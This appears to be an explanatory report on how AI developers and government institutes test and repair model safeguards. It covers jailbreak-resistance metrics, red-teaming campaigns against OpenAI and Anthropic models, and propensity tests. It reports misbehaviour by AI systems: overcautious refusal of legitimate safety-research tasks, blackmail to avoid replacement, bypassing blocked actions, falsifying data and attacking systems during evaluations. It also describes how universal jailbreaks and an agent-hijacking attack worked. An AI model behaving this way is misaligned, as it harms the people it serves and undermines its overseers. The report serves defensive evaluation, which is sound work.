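FAR.AI used a fixed test, in which the attacks are prepared in advance, as they are in the ART benchmark. An adaptive test lets attackers change their methods as they go, as the Gray Swan competitors did. Adaptive attacks are powerful but are often more complex and take more resources, so Timm and colleagues left them for a later version.

A fixed test puts every model through the same attacks, which makes the results easier to compare. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also expresses results in dollars. It estimates that an attacker using the organisation's tools at random would spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated a statistical lower bound of more than $14,000. They warn that this is "not a certificate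 of safety", and that the dollar figures measure how hard the search is rather than a market price.

The warning is justified. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample, finding no universal jailbreaks among them means that at most about 0.3% of possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. But the building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work. The experts' 500 failures make that many less likely, but they don't rule out a few.

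Other fixed tests measure how much attacks reduce a model's safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, starts with a model's ordinary safety grade, applies publicly known jailbreaks, and reports how far the grade falls. This distinguishes a model that was already unsafe from one that behaves well until it is attacked.

Research on adaptive attackers has shown that a defence that scores well against a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who responds to it. This research includes an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which AISI announced in February 2026.

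Developers therefore have reason to use both kinds of test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attacking software. It concluded that Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison helps in judging whether the new training helped, but it doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to jailbreak Astra.

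### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI tries to measure resistance to attack by recording how long its own experts take to break a system's safeguards. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covering more than 30 systems, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published by The Indian Express in May 2026, still reported major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had examined.

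The Trends Report describes a large improvement. It compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

But the expert spent the 10 minutes on the first system finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and had to develop a new attack for the second. The comparison is still relevant to a real attacker, who would also try public methods first. However, it is a poor measure of how much harder the second system would be to attack from scratch, because the 10 minutes exclude the original work of discovering the public weakness.

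The report also gives only one time for each system, with no range, though a different tester might have been lucky in two hours or still searching after twenty. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. Attack time also doesn't account for differences in equipment. In the demonstration that The Indian Express describes, the testers used software to send thousands of automated prompts, so an hour of their testing could include far more attempts than an hour of manual work.

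The choice of systems may matter even more. According to Davies, his team took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break the safeguards of recent models from different companies, a tenfold difference unrelated to progress over time. One model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a thirtyfold difference. Someone who compared a different pair of models, or tested a different subject, could have found rapid progress or none.

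The Trends Report supports the conclusion that at least one company had made biological jailbreaks take much more work by 2025. AISI attributes the gains mainly to money and effort spent on defences, such as separate classifiers. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, omits some of the report's detail. It describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which could easily suggest the broader conclusion that a typical new model was 40 times harder to attack than the one before it.

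Newer figures are for cybersecurity, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for biology. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, says that some universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 took hours to develop.

### How much ability survives

These times would matter little if the resulting answers were useless. AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information that was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. However, the institute cautions that the compliance rate in its comparison of the two systems does not measure whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

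Testers can measure how much ability a model keeps after a jailbreak by giving the jailbroken model and an unprotected version the same tasks. Clymer and colleagues suggest grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. This gives partial credit to an attack that gets vague or incomplete answers, whereas counting refusals would misclassify those answers.

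That grade compares the model only with itself. A weak model could keep all of its ability after a jailbreak and still give an attacker nothing that a search engine wouldn't, while a much stronger model could lose half its ability and still be dangerous. For this reason, two recent proposals for rating cyber jailbreaks also include what the attacker gains over other available tools.

Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale in July 2026. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a zero regardless of its other scores.

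Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before that date would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw. A rating can therefore go out of date even if neither the model nor the jailbreak changes.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since proposed a similar rating for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the rating uses four similar scores, each from zero to three, and gives the most weight to the gain in capability. The lowest capability score means no improvement over existing tools, and the highest means an ability close to that of the same model without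 safeguards. One jailbreak of a modest model could therefore meet both definitions. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### UK AISI's five steps

A developer still has to decide what all these results mean for a particular release. In February 2025 UK AISI proposed a procedure for this. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

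1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a general rule into something it can test. A ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer should also specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. **Describe the safeguards.** Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and others maintain the first two over time. A developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved.
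3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, fixed sets of test prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. **Plan reassessment.** New jailbreaks can make an old result obsolete, so the developer should decide in advance how it will keep testing after release.
5. **Judge whether it is enough.** The developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification, shares it with relevant outsiders for criticism, and ideally publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

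The order of the last two steps makes sense because the developer has to judge the plan for future testing along with the results so far. A model with good results but no plan should not pass.

Writing a specific requirement first prevents much confusion later. Testers can work out whom to imitate and which measure to use from "a novice working alone can't get reliable help with this kind of weapon," whereas "the model resists jailbreaks" is too vague to refute. But the procedure has no pass mark. The developer writes its own requirement and decides whether that requirement is met, so it could set a weak one and still document a pass thoroughly.

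### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* followed in May 2025 and introduced an example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute. The safety case addresses how much resistance is enough, which the five steps leave to the developer. In the example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk from novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

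Experts first write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them despite its safeguards, and the developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed. The red team's members should be more skilled than the average novice, be well paid when they succeed, and have no financial interest in the developer, such as shares.

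Bans are difficult to include in such a test because a tester who keeps getting banned will spend less time looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by finding out how hard it is to get a new account.

The result is a curve, E(r), that gives the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The developer feeds it into a model of how people behave. Clymer and colleagues calculate annual risk as

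R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is their chance of success after investing time *t*. Safeguards leave the useful work unchanged but add time spent evading them, so a novice takes longer to reach the same chance of success. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant, then subtracts the risk without any assistant.

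In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 20% chance of success if they complete the work. The work takes 200 days without AI and 100 days with an AI assistant that has no safeguards. Safeguards add 50 days, which the attacker spends evading them.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 200 | 5% | 0.1 |
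| Unprotected assistant | 100 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Protected assistant | 150 | 10% | 0.2 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.5 expected successes per year, and the protected one adds 0.1, so the safeguards remove four-fifths of the extra risk. But if 25% of people would persist for 150 days, the protected assistant would add 0.4, and the safeguards would remove only a fifth. The red team's result is the same in both cases. The conclusion depends on how patient would-be attackers are, which the developer has to estimate by asking experts.

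A universal jailbreak changes the evasion curve as the earlier example suggests, because the attacker spends a lot of time finding it and very little on each request after that. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, other attackers don't have to find it themselves, and the protected assistant becomes about as dangerous as the unprotected one. The developer in the example therefore keeps paying people to look for jailbreaks after release, and must fix a serious problem or restrict access within a month.

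Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month deadline in a simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed. Risk took three months to exceed the limit because people who had just started an attack still had a lot of work to do. This supports the deadline for the example, but the three-month figure comes from illustrative settings and would differ for another threat.

The researchers call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For instance, it assumes that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. They recommend erring on the side of caution, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The method is least suitable for attacks that need only a few requests or take only a few days, since the harm could occur before the developer could respond.

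## Attack findings used before particular releases

When testers break a model's safeguards before launch, the developer usually tries to repair the weakness and then releases the model. In a complete repair, the tester reports the weakness, and the developer reproduces the attack on its own copy of the system. The developer then mitigates the weakness, for example by retraining a classifier or correcting a setting, and somebody retests the system before release.

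A developer that hasn't reproduced an attack may fix the wrong problem, and without a retest nobody knows whether the fix works.

Testers can rerun the old attack, which is quick but has the usual limits of a fixed test, or attack the repaired system again from scratch, which takes much longer. It also matters who does the retest, because the developer has a launch date to meet, and which version they test, because a repair that works on a prototype may not work in the launch configuration.

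The developer is usually the main public source on how far the sequence went, even when a government institute found the weakness.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use websites and computer systems on a user's behalf, in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. It treated both as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it gave the model the High rating and activated the safeguards that go with it.

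UK AISI had been attacking those safeguards since May. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the unusually extensive access the institute had. It received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitors (models that check conversations for dangerous content). OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

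UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the weakness, OpenAI changed the product's software, its policy enforcement, or the training of its classifiers. Some weaknesses were errors in the product's configuration that could let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation at all. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed these errors. OpenAI also tested its monitors on a set of the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

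UK AISI, an outside tester, attacked a prototype repeatedly, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. OpenAI gives no result for any single repair, but reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Universal attacks on the full system were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings.

OpenAI switched off account bans for the test, and argues that a real attacker who set off so many warnings would eventually lose their account. This is plausible for someone who develops an attack from scratch, but less reassuring about someone who skips that search by using a published jailbreak.

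Other testers worked on the same safeguards. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attempted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI's engineers wrote a fix for each of these 16 before launch.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, raises a problem with this kind of evidence. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that red-teamers found, so the number they found describes the system before the fixes. It is unclear how hard it would be to find another weakness in the repaired system. The review also quotes OpenAI's figures for separate layers of protection. The model's training prevented bad answers to 88% of the inputs on one test set and 97% on another, and the monitor scored 84% on a third. If the layers failed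 independently, the 88% and 84% figures would imply that about 2% of dangerous requests get through. But a skilled attacker looks for requests that get past both layers, so the share of their requests that get through could be much higher.

### A weakness that CAISI found after launch

CAISI also worked on ChatGPT agent, but its main finding came too late to affect the launch. It used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after release. OpenAI says CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

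CAISI first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections stood in the way. It then found that it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the agent itself. The complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

For this case OpenAI documents the discovery, the report and the repair, but no retest by CAISI. The repair was probably quick partly because the fault was a conventional software flaw, which sits in a particular piece of code that an engineer can correct. A jailbreak exploits something that a model has learned, so the developer may have to retrain the model and then check that the training worked. The case also shows that a tester's persistence can matter, because an evaluator that stopped at its first assessment would have reported two flaws of no practical importance.

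### Patches and a redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, its own account of work with the two institutes, on 12 September 2025, the same day OpenAI published its account. According to Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and continued testing them afterwards.

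They received systems at every level of protection, from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, read documentation of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and talk to the company's staff daily during critical periods.

The weaknesses the testers found led to repairs of very different sizes. One let an attacker get past the classifiers completely, and Anthropic patched it. Several others involved disguising harmful material, so Anthropic improved its detection. A sophisticated universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards against the whole class of weakness rather than just block the single attack. The testers also built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using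 that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

A redesign is a more convincing response than a patch, because an attacker can often get around a patch by changing the attack slightly. But a redesign takes longer, so it is harder to finish between a discovery and a launch. In its account, Anthropic reports that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment but does not date each one, so a reader can't tell which ones led to a repair before Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 came out. The institutes kept receiving newer versions and could have checked earlier repairs, but the account includes no results from an outside retest.

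The joint work clearly changed Anthropic's safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of how attack findings were used before any particular release. Both companies wrote their accounts to show that voluntary cooperation with governments was working, and described the work in general terms. The system cards for OpenAI's next models link the findings to individual releases, which makes the gaps in the sequence easier to see.

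### GPT-5.5 and a repair that nobody outside could check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes several protections against the model's use in cyberattacks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that clearly enable harmful actions. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Security professionals who verify their identity can apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives them abilities unavailable in the ordinary product.

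UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability as well as its safeguards. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 and three for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the successful attacks don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

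Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a small group of users. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block access to the model's dangerous capabilities. A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would therefore undermine the main reason for considering its public release acceptable.

UK AISI found a universal attack that obtained forbidden content for every malicious cyber request in the test, including in longer tasks where the model works as an agent. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI supplied the requests, so the institute had not chosen them to suit its attack.

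OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. UK AISI was supposed to check the result, but it could not verify how well the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI's description of the test does not explain what the problem was or why there was no second attempt before launch. The Decoder reports that the fault was in the deployed version, but according to the card it was in the version given to UK AISI. The card is the better source, and the difference matters because a fault in the deployed version would also have affected the public product.

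#### OpenAI's other evidence

OpenAI's second source of evidence was its own campaigns, in which outside red-teamers attacked the cyber safeguards, including in longer agent tasks, while OpenAI adjusted its policies and settings. OpenAI says the campaigns confirmed that later configurations were better at resisting previously observed attacks, and that the launch configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns".

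This statement covers the last steps of the repair sequence for the attacks that those red-teamers found. It doesn't explicitly cover UK AISI's jailbreak, which the card describes separately. OpenAI may well have rerun that attack on the launch configuration, since it had the details and an obvious reason to do so, but the card doesn't report whether it did. The statement also covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't show how long a skilled tester would have needed to find a new one.

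OpenAI reported similar results for biology. Persistent expert red-teamers could make the model itself fail, but the classifier behind it identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the launch configuration blocked the ones that testers had verified. These results help explain why developers use several layers of safeguards, since other layers can stop an answer from reaching the user even when an attack on the model succeeds.

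#### The critics' reply

In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public did not know whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release. Because UK AISI had been unable to check the final safeguards, he wrote, "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." He accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and bans gave some protection. But he objected that OpenAI had judged its own work and had no obligation to listen to the institute anyway.

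Hashim's description is slightly too strong, because outside red-teamers had also taken part in the final tests. But the public knows their results only through OpenAI, and the card doesn't name the red-teamers or give the number of jailbreaks they found. Hashim is right that nobody independent had confirmed that the repair stopped UK AISI's attack.

Without a retest, the most informative outside result on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards concerns a version that OpenAI later changed, though the repair may have worked. Rerunning the finished attack would probably have taken less time than the six hours UK AISI spent developing it, so it seems a basic check would have caused little delay. A new attack on the final configuration would have been more useful, but it could easily have produced another jailbreak, as happened with the next model.

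The test results show that two models had similar abilities and that an expert could defeat the safeguards on one of them in a working day. They do not support The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos Preview.

### GPT-5.6 and repeated rounds of attack

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family eleven weeks later, on 9 July 2026. Its three models were Sol, Terra and Luna, and Sol was the most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a policy to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" the jailbreaks the company learns of, which covers nearly the whole repair sequence. OpenAI's automated systems, four private organisations and UK AISI all attacked the safeguards before launch, and the card documents a different part of the sequence for each.

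#### The automated attacks

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that may take the model hundreds of actions to complete.

With the blocking safeguards switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first allowed 10.0% of tasks, and this fell to zero after OpenAI made further repairs.

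This repair is the most precisely documented in these cases, with results from before and after it. Both results measure completed work rather than forbidden answers. But OpenAI found the weakness, repaired it and retested it without outside involvement. The result of zero also applies only to that one attack, and a new search for attacks against the repaired system would have been a harder test.

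#### The private organisations

Four private red-teaming organisations began work on 3 June and had about five weeks. Some had tested several earlier OpenAI models and already knew how the safeguards worked. The testers used a special connection that behaved like the product, and they could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they worked.

An attack counted as universal if it produced forbidden answers on several examples. OpenAI then tried such attacks on longer tasks, because it was most concerned about jailbreaks that keep working while an agent carries out a task. It revised its policies and safeguards as reports came in, and says it had mitigated everything these testers found before launch. Its description of this work omits the number of findings and which testers rechecked the fixes.

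#### UK AISI's rounds

UK AISI worked with OpenAI over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and then attacking the improved system. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round and often needed only hours to develop one. Some kept working through long agent tasks, including finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

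These findings revealed weaknesses in the part of the defence that OpenAI had designed most carefully. Like Anthropic, the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks, for much the same reason. Serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and finding a new jailbreak for each would be impractical. That difficulty offers little protection against a universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task.

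UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it learned immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. A criminal would lack these advantages and would need longer, perhaps much longer, but the test cannot establish how much longer.

OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, a more cautious claim than its statement that it had mitigated all the private testers' findings. According to the card, UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI promised additional testing, but the card does not report that UK AISI retested the launch version.

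The repeated rounds improved on the testing of GPT-5.5 because this time the institute could attack the repaired systems. The results were still discouraging. Each repair may have stopped the attack that prompted it, but a new attack of the same general kind succeeded in the next round. If jailbreaks took longer to find in later rounds, that would be a sign of progress, but the card says only that they often took hours.

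The 2025 work on biology had a better outcome, as the attacks were hard to develop and easy for OpenAI to notice. Part of the difference may come from the subject, since security professionals and attackers ask for much of the same help and a cyber classifier has to separate requests that look alike. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, the GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biological cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases.

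#### The change that users noticed

OpenAI also made Sol's launch configuration stricter. Its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company described this as a conservative setting while it continued to strengthen the system against attackers who adapt. It acknowledged that the setting would interfere with some harmless work, and let users of ChatGPT and its coding product retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

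A stricter setting can compensate for weaknesses that the developer hasn't found, but it burdens legitimate users, whereas blocking a known attack affects them little. It is therefore a sensible response when an evaluator expects more jailbreaks, but it does not stop an attacker who has a working universal jailbreak.

Sol would also be more dangerous than GPT-5.5 if someone bypassed its safeguards. It completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient. It argued that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets without human help, that an attacker would have to overcome several other barriers, and that wide access would help defenders more than attackers. UK AISI's findings count against only one part of this case, the safeguards' resistance to a skilled attacker,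 but OpenAI's conclusion would then depend on the other parts being right.

### Old attacks as a test for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, explains that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It did so mainly because of Astra's ability and an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents had compromised another company's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI does not attribute the delay to a particular jailbreak.

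OpenAI checked Astra against the jailbreaks found in earlier testing, making resistance to them a requirement for release. It also built more of the defence into the model itself. Most of GPT-5.6's improvement had come from the system around the model, such as new classifiers applied to its internal activity. The model by itself resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

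Comparisons of this kind can make the newer model look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks that automated attackers had designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and acknowledges that those models were bound to do badly on it. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the attacks from an attacker it had not used to produce Astra's training data. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapt during a conversation, and counted a success only if the model resisted every attempt in the series. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is more convincing because these attackers were quite different from the ones in its training.

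Both tests used the model without the classifiers that protect it in the product. They can show that one layer of defense has become stronger, but their results aren't directly comparable with those from UK AISI's attacks on the whole system.

OpenAI also reports outside testing for jailbreaks, followed by repairs. *Path to Astra* does not name the organisations, but the card names Gray Swan, which tested the related problem of indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's own automated tests of that problem, the share of attempts resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier value. The attacker was GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist such attacks. An outside test with different attacks can help check whether the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's methods.

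The table shows the documented sequence for each case. "Outside retest" means someone other than the developer tested the system again after a repair.

| Model | Tester | Version tested | Finding | Change made | Outside retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biology | UK AISI | Prototypes and the full product, with account bans off | More than a dozen reported weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks | Fixes to software, enforcement and classifiers | Yes, in repeated rounds; no results for single repairs |
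| ChatGPT agent, computer security | CAISI | Released product | Two flaws that allowed control of a user's session when combined with an attack on the agent | Fix within one business day | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and UK AISI | Several versions of the classifiers, before and after deployment | Ways past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks | Patches, better detection and a redesign | Testing continued; no retest result reported |
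| GPT-5.5, cyber | UK AISI | Version before the final safeguard updates | Universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work | Several safeguard updates | No; a configuration problem prevented verification |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | OpenAI's outside red-teamers | Several configurations, including the final one | High-severity jailbreaks, number not given | Changes to policies and settings | Yes, according to OpenAI, for attacks from these campaigns |
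| GPT-5.6, cyber | OpenAI's automated attackers | Sol with its safeguards | Universal jailbreak that allowed 10% of benchmark tasks | Further safeguards, which reduced the figure to 0% | No; OpenAI did the retest |
| GPT-5.6, biology and cyber | Four private organisations | Special connection that behaved like the product | Findings not listed individually | OpenAI says it mitigated all of them before launch | Not specified |
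| GPT-5.6, cyber | UK AISI | Successive versions before launch | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported ones | Yes, between rounds; none reported for the launch version |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and outside testers | Model without product safeguards in the published jailbreak scores | Better resistance than earlier models | Robustness training and checks against old jailbreaks | OpenAI reports outside testing and repairs in general terms |

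## Testing for deception, sabotage and test-gaming by the model

A model can do harm without being jailbroken, even when its user has ordinary aims. It may lie about what it has done, sabotage a task it objects to, or break into a system because that looks like the only way to finish. Researchers use propensity tests to look for this behaviour. Serious cases are rare in everyday use, and a tester reading transcripts might wait a long time for one, so researchers construct situations that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave.

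### From a staged experiment to a system card

An influential example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put models from several developers to work in fictional companies, with access to company e-mail. Some models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced by a newer system. The researchers had deliberately removed most of the harmless options, so the experiment showed that models could act against an employer but gave little indication of how often they would.

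A test for every new release has to be quicker to set up than that. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in October 2025, automates most of the work. The tester describes a scenario in plain language, and a second model plays the user and makes up the output of every tool that the tested model calls. Souly, Kirk and colleagues built a more realistic version of Petri for the British institute, which they describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They cite *Agentic Misalignment* for some of their scenarios and also use the threat of replacement to pressure the model.

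AISI published its first results, on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. In 2026 it ran the same set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI reported in its system card that the model did not sabotage safety research in the tests and very rarely refused to help with it. It took little more than a year for the methods of a staged experiment to appear in another company's system card. OpenAI also requires an Astra model to pass the company's own alignment tests before employees can widely use it as a coding agent.

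### A coding assistant inside an AI company

In the British case study, four models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot) played a coding assistant at an AI company. Souly and colleagues asked them to help change, improve or monitor a model, which in some scenarios was the assistant itself. Tasks included writing training data to make the model less inclined to protect itself and choosing a monitor for its traffic. An assistant whose values conflicted with the aim could deliberately do the work badly to keep the model closer to those values.

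The team varied the goal of the research, the task, the threat of replacement, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Many scenarios differed in only one of these factors, which helped show what was changing the model's behaviour.

The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a small share of the conversations, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms. The model usually had a sensible reason for doing less than the best possible work.

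Open refusal was the more common problem. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often declined to help, mainly because they objected to the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing. They sometimes argued that an AI system should not help to train itself without human approval. Removing the threat of replacement made no overall difference. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help one of the researchers format the study's scenario descriptions.

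An open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage because the researcher knows the work is still undone. But frequent refusals would slow safety research, and they also weaken the sabotage result because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. The models refused most often in the scenarios the team designed to provoke them. Petri can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, which recovers some of the lost opportunities to test for sabotage.

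Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will notice. Their result is reasonable evidence that these four models do not readily sabotage safety research, but it cannot rule out more careful sabotage.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the published test results support this. Each figure in the table is the share of runs in which the model misbehaved. OpenAI's figures are for the models without the extra safeguards in its products.

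| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that an automated reviewer had blocked | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted shortcut during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions from a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
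| Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in office tasks | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data labels in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked actions and warnings after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have practised on them. It developed the test with the planted shortcut after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July. In this test, a second flag sat in the system surrounding the exercise, and a well-behaved model would leave it alone even if its legitimate attempts kept failing. Astra never tried to capture this flag, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had penalised cheating in other training tasks, but says it did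 not build training exercises to match this test.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, as reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote the test after several incidents, including one in which models acted against real people and organisations during the institute's own cyber testing in July.

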